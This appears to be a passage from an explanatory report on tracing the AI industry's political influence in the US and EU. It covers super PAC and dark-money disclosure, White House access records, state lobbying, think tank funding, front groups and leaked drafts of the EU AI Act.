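Federal lobbying reports hardly cover election money, White House access or state lobbying, so outsiders have to track each through different records. Election records are by far the most complete, while the White House does not make most of its records public.

### What a super PAC must report

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Two court rulings in 2010, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, made them possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the filings online. The public learns about an advertisement within days but may wait months to learn who paid for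 it.

| Report | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, most of the year | 48 hours after an ad runs, once spending on a race reaches $10,000 | Payee, amount, purpose, and the candidate supported or opposed |
| Spending, last 20 days before a vote | 24 hours after an ad runs, once spending reaches $1,000 | The same |
| Regular report | Monthly or quarterly | All spending, and donors who gave more than $200 |
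| Pre-election report, 2026 | 22 October, for money up to 14 October | The same as a regular report |
| Post-election report, 2026 | 3 December, for 15 October to 23 November | The same as a regular report |

A donor who gave on 15 October 2026 could stay unnamed until a month after the 3 November election. The spending rules come from the FEC's *24-hour reports* and its page on 48-hour reports, and the dates come from its *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)*.

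Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centres, reported no donations up to 30 September, then spent $400,000 on a Senate race in South Carolina (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 16 October 2026). The public could see which candidate it backed, but its latest report did not show who had funded the spending.

### How a nonprofit can hide the donor

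Even a complete donor list may not name the person who supplied the money. US tax law recognises "social welfare" organisations, known as 501(c)(4)s, which may take part in politics and generally need not name their donors to the public. Such a group can fund a super PAC in three steps:

1. A company or individual gives money to the nonprofit.
2. The nonprofit gives money to the super PAC.
3. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor.

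When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC can accurately report the nonprofit as its donor without the public learning who supplied the money. A nonprofit that buys election advertising itself has to disclose certain donors, so giving through a super PAC can be more private than spending directly. Critics call these nonprofits "dark money" groups.

A nonprofit can also form just before an election and fund super PACs. In 2026, one gave at least $26 million to a cluster of Democratic super PACs only weeks after it formed, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint. The case has no known link to AI companies, but nothing in the rules would stop them from funding super PACs in the same way.

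Federal law forbids giving in another person's name, but investigators would have to show that the nonprofit merely passed on someone else's contribution. The FEC needs four votes from its six commissioners to open an investigation, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. For much of 2025 it had fewer than four commissioners. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) argues that the commission's decisions have also made it easier for wealthy interests to hide behind "straw" donors, people or companies that give on someone else's behalf.

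Anonymity can protect people who support a political cause from reprisals. For that reason, the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that Alabama could not force the civil rights group NAACP to hand over its membership list. An engineer who funds a campaign against an employer's political position might also fear reprisals. This argument for anonymity is much weaker for a company that gives millions of dollars to influence how it is regulated.

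### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026?

Two rival networks did most of the AI industry's election spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each runs one super PAC for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future's donors are fairly easy to identify because it is a super PAC. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. The founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, runs ads for a national AI law and need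 not publish its donors.

Public First's money is harder to trace because its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4). The public knows that Anthropic gave it $40 million because Anthropic announced the gift. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

Anthropic donated to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Koltai found in the filings of Public First Action's three super PACs that the nonprofit had given them $1 million, $15.4 million and $7.9 million, or $24.3 million in all. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, whom it does not have to name. Anthropic's gift may still have helped the super PACs indirectly, because money for staff and policy campaigns frees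 other donations for elections.

The $24.3 million equals about 31 percent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races. This is the best available estimate of the share whose original source is unknown, but it is rough because the filings Koltai used end before the last weeks of the campaign and the super PACs may not have spent everything they received. This particular gap is on the pro-regulation side, which anyone who looked only at the industry's critics would miss.

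Smaller groups also campaigned for regulation. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for tech workers and unions, launched in June with $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, another new group, announced $4 million in spending.

### Why the totals range from $79 million to $200 million

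*Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) quotes Michael Beckel of Issue One, who in April 2026 put major AI players' investment in super PAC operations at "almost $200 million and counting". This figure measures money going into political groups, though it is often repeated as the industry's election spending. The groups spent much less than that on campaigning for or against candidates.

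| Figure | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Almost $200 million | Issue One, April | Money that AI players were putting into super PAC operations |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center, September | Gifts from AI developers and leading individuals to super PACs and dark-money groups |
| $125 million | Koltai, November | Money received by Leading the Future |
| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, as reported by Stan, November | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |

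The September total is lower than the April one, even though donations continued in between, so the two groups probably counted different donors. The best final figure for the congressional campaign is the $79 million from a tracker that the writer Molly White built on FEC data. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives $250 million for the AI and cryptocurrency industries together, of which cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million, leaving about $80 million for AI. Late corrections could still change the total slightly.

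None of these figures includes elections for state office, where committees usually report to state authorities. For instance, Meta set up a super PAC in August 2025 to support candidates for state office in California.

Adding up every committee's payments would count some dollars more than once. Leading the Future passed $20 million each to its Democratic super PAC, Think Big, and its Republican one, American Mission, and both then reported their own spending on ads. White's method avoids the duplication by counting spending on races instead of transfers.

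Leading the Future's reported spending and cash leave around $60 million of its $125 million in donations unexplained. Hashim and Irwin report that its network had spent $28.4 million on races by mid-October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the news site The Intercept, puts its cash at $34 million. Some of the remaining money may have gone on running costs or on advertising that named no candidate. Some may never have arrived, since Hashim and Irwin report that Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI staff.

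The Intercept also found that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A super PAC must name the companies it pays, but if a company is new and has no public record, outsiders cannot see where the money goes next. A watchdog group alleges the arrangement broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

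### What the election records show about influence

The most expensive AI fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. These figures come from Stan and add up to slightly more than the $21.3 million that Sledge counted. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Outsiders can trace almost all of the advertising money but may still struggle to tell which side got the policy it wanted.

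After the primaries the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. White describes cryptocurrency groups using a similar strategy, giving small amounts to likely winners to reward loyalty and improve the groups' success rate. If AI groups did the same, they may have wanted gratitude from future members of Congress more than to change election results. The filings record only spending, so they can't confirm that motive.

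Voters would have learned little from the ads themselves. Koltai's team at the investigative news organisation Bellingcat analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Leading the Future's network paid for one ad praising a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also changed their message about Trump to suit the audience. None of the ads that Koltai describes from either network mentioned AI. Viewers would have seen only a name such as American Mission, and would have had to look up its filings to learn that Andreessen Horowitz was behind it.

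### Who gets access to the White House?

Much American AI policy, such as the December 2025 order against state AI laws, comes from the president and federal agencies rather than from Congress. The election totals above exclude donations to the president's own projects. An inaugural committee, which pays for the celebrations when a president takes office, must report its donors to the FEC. Trump's committee reported $1 million each from Meta, Amazon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In October 2025 the White House also published a list of donors to its new ballroom, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not the amounts they gave.

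**Visitor logs** show who came to the White House and whom they met, but no law requires the White House to publish them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that freedom of information law does not cover records of visits to the president's own office. Barack Obama's administration voluntarily released most of its logs. Donald Trump's first administration ended the practice in 2017, Joe Biden's resumed it in 2021, and Trump's second ended it again in 2025. People can start to request records from Trump's current term in 2034, five years after it ends, though some may stay closed for longer.

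Even when the White House visitor logs were public, they named the visitor and the person visited but not the visitor's employer, and they rarely gave the subject of the meeting. Monitors had to recognise lobbyists' names and guess why they had come. Without the logs, outsiders mainly know about meetings the White House chooses to publicise, such as Trump's dinner for technology leaders on 4 September 2025. An unpublicised meeting between an AI company and a presidential adviser may leave no public trace beyond the words "White House" in a lobbying report.

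**Ethics waivers** have revealed more. Officials who take part in government decisions that affect their own finances commit a crime unless the government grants them a waiver. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received waivers for both subjects, which the White House published. They described the investments that he and his firm had sold or were selling, but not the value of their remaining investments. In November 2025, the New York Times compared the waivers and financial filings with company records and counted 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The filings had classified hundreds of these companies as software or hardware businesses.

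Sacks's spokeswoman rejected the claim of a conflict of interest. The waivers do not prove that Sacks made any decision for personal gain, since an adviser with no investments might have favoured the same policies. But they are unusually useful among White House records because they let reporters check a conflict that would otherwise have been only a rumour.

**Advisory committees** face stricter rules. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a group that includes people from outside government and gives it collective advice must normally announce its meetings, open them to the public, publish its documents and have a balanced membership. The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created, followed these rules, so the public could read its recommendations and see that a Google executive was its first vice-chair.

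Officials can avoid these duties by asking executives for advice one at a time. A group can also fall outside the law if only federal officials belong to it. In 2005 an appeals court rejected a challenge to Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force because the company representatives who allegedly took part had no vote or veto. In October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin. Under the 2005 ruling, AI companies could brief the task force regularly without triggering the law's open-meeting requirement if only officials vote.

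**Public comments** show most clearly what companies wanted, because they give each company's position in its own words. In February 2025 the White House science office asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, and it later published more than 10,000 responses. OpenAI asked for federal rules that would override state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips and for government testing of models for national security risks.

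The comment period closed in mid-March, and the White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds, a milder step than OpenAI had proposed. The published comments do not show what companies told officials during the four months in between, when staff were choosing among the proposals.

### What California reveals that Illinois does not

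State disclosure laws matter because states have written most of America's binding AI rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

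California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing the bills they lobbied on and their total lobbying spending. The rules cover lobbying the governor to sign or veto a bill as well as lobbying legislators. Researchers can therefore find which companies lobbied on SB 1047. Like the federal reports, California's do not show how much a company spent on each bill or whether it supported the bill. Committee analyses provide some of the missing positions by listing registered supporters and opponents.

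The reports came too late to help anyone follow the debate over the veto. Spending from July to September, when the bill went through its final votes and reached Newsom, did not have to be reported until 31 October, a month after he vetoed it.

Illinois discloses much less about money. Its lobbyists register, name their clients and report what they spend on officials, such as meals and gifts, but not what clients pay them. These rules applied in spring 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic supported rival bills. The bill OpenAI supported would, in Munis's summary, exempt developers of the most advanced models from liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's choice, SB3261, would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure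 50 or more people.

In Illinois, as in California, outsiders can learn which side a company took on a bill. Anyone can file a "witness slip" before a committee hearing to record support or opposition, and the legislature publishes the slips online. But no state report would show whether OpenAI or Anthropic paid its Illinois lobbyists more, or whether either company raised its spending as the bills advanced.

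Federal election filings can show political spending that state lobbying records don't cover. Wiener ran for Congress in 2026, and in October Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting his campaign, according to Hashim and Irwin. The gift is on the federal record, though no one could have predicted it from California's quarterly reports on SB 1047.

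## Who pays for the think tanks and advocacy groups in the AI debate?

Officials who write AI rules also take advice from think tanks, charities and campaign groups, most of which depend on donors. Neither the EU nor the US federal government requires these organisations to publish a full list of their funders. Some publish one anyway, some name a few donors and others name none.

### What donors get for their money

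Think tank staff in Washington brief officials, suggest questions for congressional hearings, testify at them and sometimes help to draft laws, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*. The institute, itself a think tank that campaigns for a less militarised US foreign policy, cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who argued that funding think tanks can be as valuable as paying lobbyists because fewer rules apply. A company that sends a lobbyist to a Senate office to discuss an AI bill has to include the cost in its quarterly lobbying report, but it usually doesn't have to include a donation to a think tank whose researcher visits the same office.

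Donors can also gain access to policymakers. In September 2021, while the EU was negotiating its law on digital markets, the Atlantic Council invited the EU's justice commissioner to a dinner with Apple, one of its funders. The dinner was off the record and no notes exist, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies. SOMO also describes think tank events where several speakers came from organisations that the same company funds.

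### Do funders change what think tanks publish?

Corporate funding is weak evidence that a think tank's work is biased, because companies can choose to fund researchers who already agree with them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft support, made this point to SOMO. It called the suggestion that funding explains its conclusions "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it had sometimes criticised large technology companies. SOMO replied that companies fund such groups because their analysis will mostly support the companies' positions.

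ITIF's researchers may believe what they write, but tech money may still give their view much more exposure than the opposing one. An official who reads ten studies against a rule and one in favour may conclude that most experts oppose it.

Some evidence suggests that money also affects what researchers write. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed dozens of current and former think tank staff and grant managers who worked on nuclear weapons policy. All 45 think tanks in their sample acknowledged receiving money from nuclear contractors or from governments with a stake in the weapons. Interviewees described censoring themselves, and one grant manager said a "very disloyal" recipient knows the money might stop. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) publicised the findings, and the Quincy Institute, which publishes that magazine,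 relies on them heavily. Interviews can't establish how common such self-censorship is.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018), in *Hall of Mirrors*, measured the effect of corporate donations on a large scale. When an American agency proposes a rule, anyone may send comments. The five economists matched companies' charitable grants with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 and found three patterns:

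1. A nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if it had recently received a grant from that company's foundation, according to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth.
2. The nonprofit's comments resembled the company's, and the similar wording did not hide opposite opinions.
3. When the company's recent grantees also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments.

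The researchers accounted for companies and their foundations tending to support groups with similar interests, so shared interests alone do not easily explain the first result. The third result is less conclusive, because an agency can discuss an argument at length and still reject it. The data cover many industries and end years before the current AI debate. But the study identifies a specific way hidden funding could mislead officials, who may treat two comments as independent when one commenter has funded the other.

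Funders' influence on think tanks varies from case to case. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took $250,000 to write a private report on an arms-control arrangement that the United Arab Emirates wanted to join. By contrast, when the Atlantic Council let the Emirati ambassador comment on a draft about Iran, the author accepted a few small changes and kept the main argument. In the best-known case involving a technology company, New America, whose donors included Google and the chairman of Google's parent company, parted with a team that had praised an EU fine on Google (Bruckner 2017). New America denied that Google had asked for this, but the dispute damaged the credibility of its other research.

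Companies can also influence researchers without giving them money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control much of the data that outsiders need to study their products. A university team with no corporate funding may still need a company's permission to do its work.

Readers can often check a study directly, whoever paid for it. The Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to ITIF, estimated in 2021 that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's own cost study, objected that the estimate applied a cost to all AI investment, when only high-risk systems would bear it. That objection would be just as strong if the centre had no tech funding. Knowing who funded a study mainly helps a busy official decide which studies to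 check first.

### What the EU register reveals about funders

A think tank that registers as non-commercial must declare its total budget, but it only has to name funders that gave both more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of that budget. Larger organisations can therefore keep larger gifts private. A group with a budget of €500,000 must name a company that gives it €60,000, but a group with €5 million could take €400,000 from each of five tech companies, two-fifths of its income, and name none of them.

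Many other organisations name no funders because they declare that they represent only their own interests or those of their members, which exempts them from disclosing their funding. The European Court of Auditors found that 1,207 of the 3,529 registrants listed as "NGOs, platforms, networks and similar" had made this declaration in 2022. Some of them were probably right to do so, since an alliance of patient groups, for example, does represent its members. The auditors described a risk that NGOs could avoid disclosure this way, but did not claim that all of them had. They found no evidence that the secretariat had systematically checked the declarations of older registrants, although it must now check those of new ones. Think tanks register under a separate heading, so the auditors' figure does not cover them.

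SOMO identifies tech companies behind several organisations that lobby or publish in Brussels, but it doesn't give the amounts.

| Organisation | What it is | Tech money SOMO identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Data Innovation | Think tank, part of ITIF | Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft support ITIF |
| European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE) | Think tank | Google funded a report on platform rules |
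| Atlantic Council | American think tank active in Europe | Apple |
| Allied for Startups | Network of start-up associations | Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft |
| ACT, The App Association | Trade association for small tech firms | Mainly Apple |

A company that pays for half of a think tank's staff has much more influence over it than a company that pays for one report, but a list of funders without amounts does not show the difference.

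SOMO also found that nine of the academics and civil society representatives in the expert group that advised the Commission on AI ethics from 2018 had funding ties to big technology companies. Counting only the group's industry seats would have missed these ties. They do not show how any of the nine argued or voted.

### What an American tax return reveals

Most American nonprofits file a yearly tax return called Form 990, which anyone can read. It shows their revenue and spending, the pay of their top staff and the grants they made. It also divides revenue into broad categories such as contributions and investment income. Charities list their large donors on a separate schedule for the tax authority, but the law lets them remove the names from the public copy.

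The main reason is donors' privacy. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. The court held that the rule could deter people from supporting causes, much as it had in the NAACP case.

Investigators can sometimes trace funding through donors' records. Private foundations, including those set up by companies, must publish a list of their grants, but companies that give directly do not have to. A large foundation's grant for AI safety research is therefore easier to trace than a tech company's direct donation to a think tank, unless the company or the think tank announces the donation.

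In August 2026 OpenAI announced gifts for 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI, choosing recipients across the political spectrum (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). They included the American Enterprise Institute on the right and the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats. The projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's website. That averages about $71,000 in cash per project, which is small for a large think tank. The American Enterprise Institute publishes no donor list, so the public knows about this gift only because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

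### How trackers grade disclosure

Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks* (2014) rated think tanks around the world on how openly they reported their funding. It held that think tanks can accept money from companies or governments as long as they don't hide it. Transparify last updated its ratings in 2018.

The Quincy Institute started a new tracker for the United States in 2025. It gives up to five stars for the answers to these questions:

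- Does the think tank publish a list of donors?
- Is the list free of anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more?
- Does the think tank update it every year?
- Does it give exact amounts, which earns two stars, or at least sort donors into four or more ranges, which earns one?

Of the first 50 think tanks, 9 were transparent, 23 were partly transparent and 18 disclosed nothing about their donors. The partly transparent ones can still hide a lot. Brookings listed nine anonymous donors who together gave almost $4 million in 2023, although its policy denies anonymity to companies and governments. The Council on Foreign Relations puts its largest corporate members in a $100,000 category, so a gift of $10 million would look the same as one of $100,000. Meta's open-ended band in the EU register creates the same problem.

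By March 2026 the tracker covered 75 think tanks, of which about 40 percent disclosed no donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). The original figure was 36 percent, but the institute had since added 25 organisations, so the increase does not show that think tanks became more secretive. In a separate international survey, 35 percent of North American think tanks disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa (On Think Tanks, *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?*, 2025). The survey covers only think tanks that chose to respond.

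The Think Tank Funding Tracker grades organisations on whether they name their donors, but it records money from only three sources: foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. Its list of contractors includes IBM and the data analysis company Palantir, but it has no category for AI companies, so a gift from OpenAI or Meta would normally go uncounted. It also relies on what think tanks disclose themselves, so it leaves out anything revealed by journalists or leaks. For AI, its grades are therefore more useful than its totals, because they show which donor lists are worth searching by hand for tech companies.

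The institute chose its three categories partly because they fit its campaign against militarism. It gave itself four stars and noted that its own employees did the grading. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so anyone can check a grade. The institute also states that its data do not show that donors caused any think tank's views.

Ratings of organisations miss the outside jobs of individual researchers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence and found that 5 of its 17 authors had not disclosed links to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article's arguments may still be sound, but lawmakers could have mistaken all 17 authors for disinterested academics.

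Witnesses before committees of the US House of Representatives must fill in a conflict-of-interest form, but the Senate has no equivalent. At a House hearing on autonomous drones, a fellow of the Hudson Institute disclosed that three arms manufacturers funded the institute. But in 2021 a Quincy Institute adviser reported that fewer than 30 percent of think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee had fully disclosed their donors.

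### Philanthropists who worry about AI risk

Wealthy donors also pay for much of the work supporting stricter AI rules. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also warned that licensing advanced AI would protect leading companies from competitors.

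Two months later Politico described a similar arrangement on the industry side, in which Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a long-established scientific society. In both cases an intermediary selected the fellows, which puts some distance between the donor and the office. But senators still got free AI expertise from people whose salaries came from one side or the other of the debate.

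The research on selection and self-censorship applies to these donors as well. Someone who takes a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy may have worried about AI catastrophes long before applying. A researcher at a safety group that gets most of its budget from one foundation may hesitate to publish a finding that AI risks are small. AI safety groups can depend more on a single donor than tech-funded think tanks do, because fewer philanthropists give to the field.

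The two kinds of donor have different motives. Meta makes more money if the rules on training data are loose, while a foundation doesn't sell AI. The distinction is less clear for Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic, a company that supports some of the rules that safety groups want. Critics of these groups see the investment as evidence of self-interest. Supporters can reply that a donor who wanted only profit would be unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on warnings about the industry's products.

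Philanthropic money is often easier to see. Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants and their amounts. The Future of Life Institute, which lobbied in Brussels for strict rules on general-purpose models, discloses that the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it assets worth about $665 million in 2021. These disclosures do not help an official who meets a fellow or expert and does not think to look up who pays them.

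### When does a funded group become a front group?

A front group misleads people about whom it speaks for, presenting itself as independent while a company or industry funds or directs it. Corporate money alone does not make a group a front, or every trade association would be one.

The Connected Commerce Council (3C) fits the description best among SOMO's examples. During the negotiations on the EU's digital markets law, it sent members of the European Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small businesses. Journalists contacted the signatories, and most did not remember signing. A lobbying firm ran the group, and Google funded its work in the EU. The council replied that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website, which addresses the charge of hidden funding but not whether the businesses had agreed to the letter.

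The evidence against ACT, the app developers' association, is more disputed. Former employees told Bloomberg that Apple played a dominant role behind the scenes in setting ACT's positions. ACT denied that its sponsors have any authority over its positions and accused one former employee of taking money to mislead journalists. SOMO noted that Bloomberg had cited four employees.

American reporters have also used the label "front group" for AI groups. Futurism called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition a front group through which OpenAI could appeal to federal regulators and head off tougher state laws. But OpenAI had publicly backed a California ballot measure with almost the same name in January 2026, so its interest in the cause was already public. The label would be fairer if parents or charities had joined the coalition without knowing that OpenAI was involved.

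### The "EU needs AI" letter

On 19 September 2024 the open letter *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* appeared as an advertisement in the Financial Times. It warned that Europe would miss out on AI because its data protection authorities had created uncertainty about which data companies could use to train models. The signatories, who included the heads of Ericsson, SAP and Spotify, described themselves as companies, researchers and institutions "integral to Europe".

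Meta coordinated the letter, according to MediaPost's *Criteo, Ericsson, Meta, Others Sign Open Letter To EU On AI Regulation*. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had paid for its publication. Meta had a direct interest in the outcome because it had paused plans a few months earlier to train its models on Europeans' posts after regulators objected. The letter lists Zuckerberg and Meta's chief AI scientist among its signatories but does not identify Meta as the organiser.

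In its 2026 league table, LobbyControl calls the campaign deceptive. It claims that Meta employed, financed or had a close partnership with at least a third of the supporters, but it doesn't name them. One published version of the letter has 49 names, so a third would be 17 people, but only two list Meta as their employer. If LobbyControl used that version, it must have counted at least 15 others because of funding or a partnership, and these ties can be strong or slight.

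EssilorLuxottica, whose chief executive signed the letter, makes smart glasses with Meta, and the two companies had extended their agreement that same week. Several signatories came from think tanks or advocacy groups, including ECIPE, the Tony Blair Institute, Italy's Institute for Competitiveness, the French think tank La villa numeris and Consumer Choice Center Europe. The letter lists their job titles but not their funders. The Tony Blair Institute's best-known tech donor is Larry Ellison of Oracle, so a count of ties to Meta could leave out the institute despite its substantial tech funding.

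Even if LobbyControl's share is right, up to two-thirds of the supporters had no such tie, and many had their own reasons to want clearer data rules. Meyer (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*, reported that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who has fought Meta in court for years, agreed that regulators had been inconsistent. Schrems did not want the looser rules Meta sought. The letter's complaint was therefore partly justified, but its list of names made support for Meta's remedy look more independent than it was.

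Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the one-third claim. It also did not respond when a human rights group invited it to answer two other reports on tech lobbying in early 2026, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The cost of the advertisement belongs in Meta's declared lobbying spending, but no one could connect it to the letter from that yearly figure.

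## What have leaks, document requests and whistleblowers revealed?

Registers, meeting lists and tax returns seldom show what a company asked officials to do. Monitors learn that mostly from papers not written for the public. Someone with access may leak such a paper to a news outlet or a campaign site. Anyone may file a document request, which obliges an authority to release its records unless a legal exception applies. An insider may also report what an employer has done. On AI policy, leaks have mainly exposed draft laws and requests have exposed companies' lobbying, while insiders have disclosed very little.

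### Leaked drafts of the AI Act

Draft EU laws often leak because many people receive them, first in the Commission's departments and later in the Parliament and the governments of the 27 member states. In April 2021 Politico obtained a Commission draft of the AI Act a week before the official proposal.

The fullest leak came near the end of the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. On 21 January 2024 governments received the text that officials had worked out after December's political deal. The next day Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor of the news site Euractiv, posted it online. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* that the 892-page document set the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions beside the agreed wording. Shortly afterwards Laura Caroli, an adviser in the Parliament, posted a consolidated version of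 258 pages.

National experts were to discuss the AI Act text on 24 January and ambassadors were to approve it on 2 February, according to the law firm Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024). Outsiders had 11 days with it before the ambassadors' vote, one day less than the governments. Kirsten Rulf, who had negotiated on the Act for the German chancellery, told Tech Monitor that the schedule was "incredibly tight", especially for countries like Germany, where each ministry is responsible for its own subjects.

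The leak came too late for most campaigning, though France was still considering whether it could block the deal over the rules for general-purpose models. The leaked text was more useful for understanding the law. An IAPP researcher noticed that some duties for high-risk systems would start only after 36 months, which had attracted little attention during the December talks.

### How the Digital Omnibus leaked

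The Omnibus drafts came out earlier in the process, before the Commission had made a formal proposal.

| Date in 2025 | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Germany's proposals for simplifying EU data protection law, posted by netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights |
| By 10 November | The Commission's working draft on AI, with no general delay to the AI Act |
| 18 November | A newer draft that delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 |
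| 19 November | The official proposal, with a delay of up to 16 months |

Germany's paper is a rare case of a leaked request whose effect has been officially confirmed. The Commission acknowledged in its impact assessment that the paper had contributed to the package, according to Frankfurt School's *Stellungnahme zu Einzelregelungen* (2026). However, the request came from a government and concerned data protection rather than the AI Act.

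Agence Europe's *With its 'Digital Omnibus', Commission wants to reopen GDPR* described a working draft dated 31 October. datenrecht.ch's *Omnibus I und II zur Vereinfachung des EU-Digitalrechts* (2025) noted that the drafts of both Omnibus laws were available through netzpolitik.org. *LEAKED* (2025), the law firm CMS's analysis of the AI draft, published on 10 November, reported that makers of generative AI already on the market would get an extra year to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The leak thus gave companies and their lawyers as much extra time as it gave campaigners.

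On 13 November, 128 civil society groups sent the Commission an open letter (Amnesty International, 2025). One civil society letter, published in German as LobbyControl's *Die EU muss hart erkämpften Schutz für digitale Menschenrechte bewahren*, called for an immediate end to any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the EU's data protection law. The Commission still went ahead with publication on 19 November.

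The drafts that circulated in early November left out the most important change, a delay to the AI Act. On 10 November Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported in its headline that there would be no "stop-the-clock" for the Act. Eight days later Euronews (2025) reported a leaked draft that included a delay, which France's AI minister supported at a summit in Berlin. The official proposal kept the delay, as Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains. Anyone who prepared a response from the first leak would have missed it. Comparing the versions suggests that the Commission added the delay, or settled on it, in the last weeks before publication, which helps monitors narrow their search for meetings about it.

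Reporters also make mistakes when they have only hours to read a legal draft. Euronews wrote that the proposal would let companies, instead of a national authority, assess whether a system was high-risk. The AI Act already allowed this. The proposal removed companies' duty to register a system in a public database after deciding that it was not high-risk.

### The 226 pages and the Austrian database

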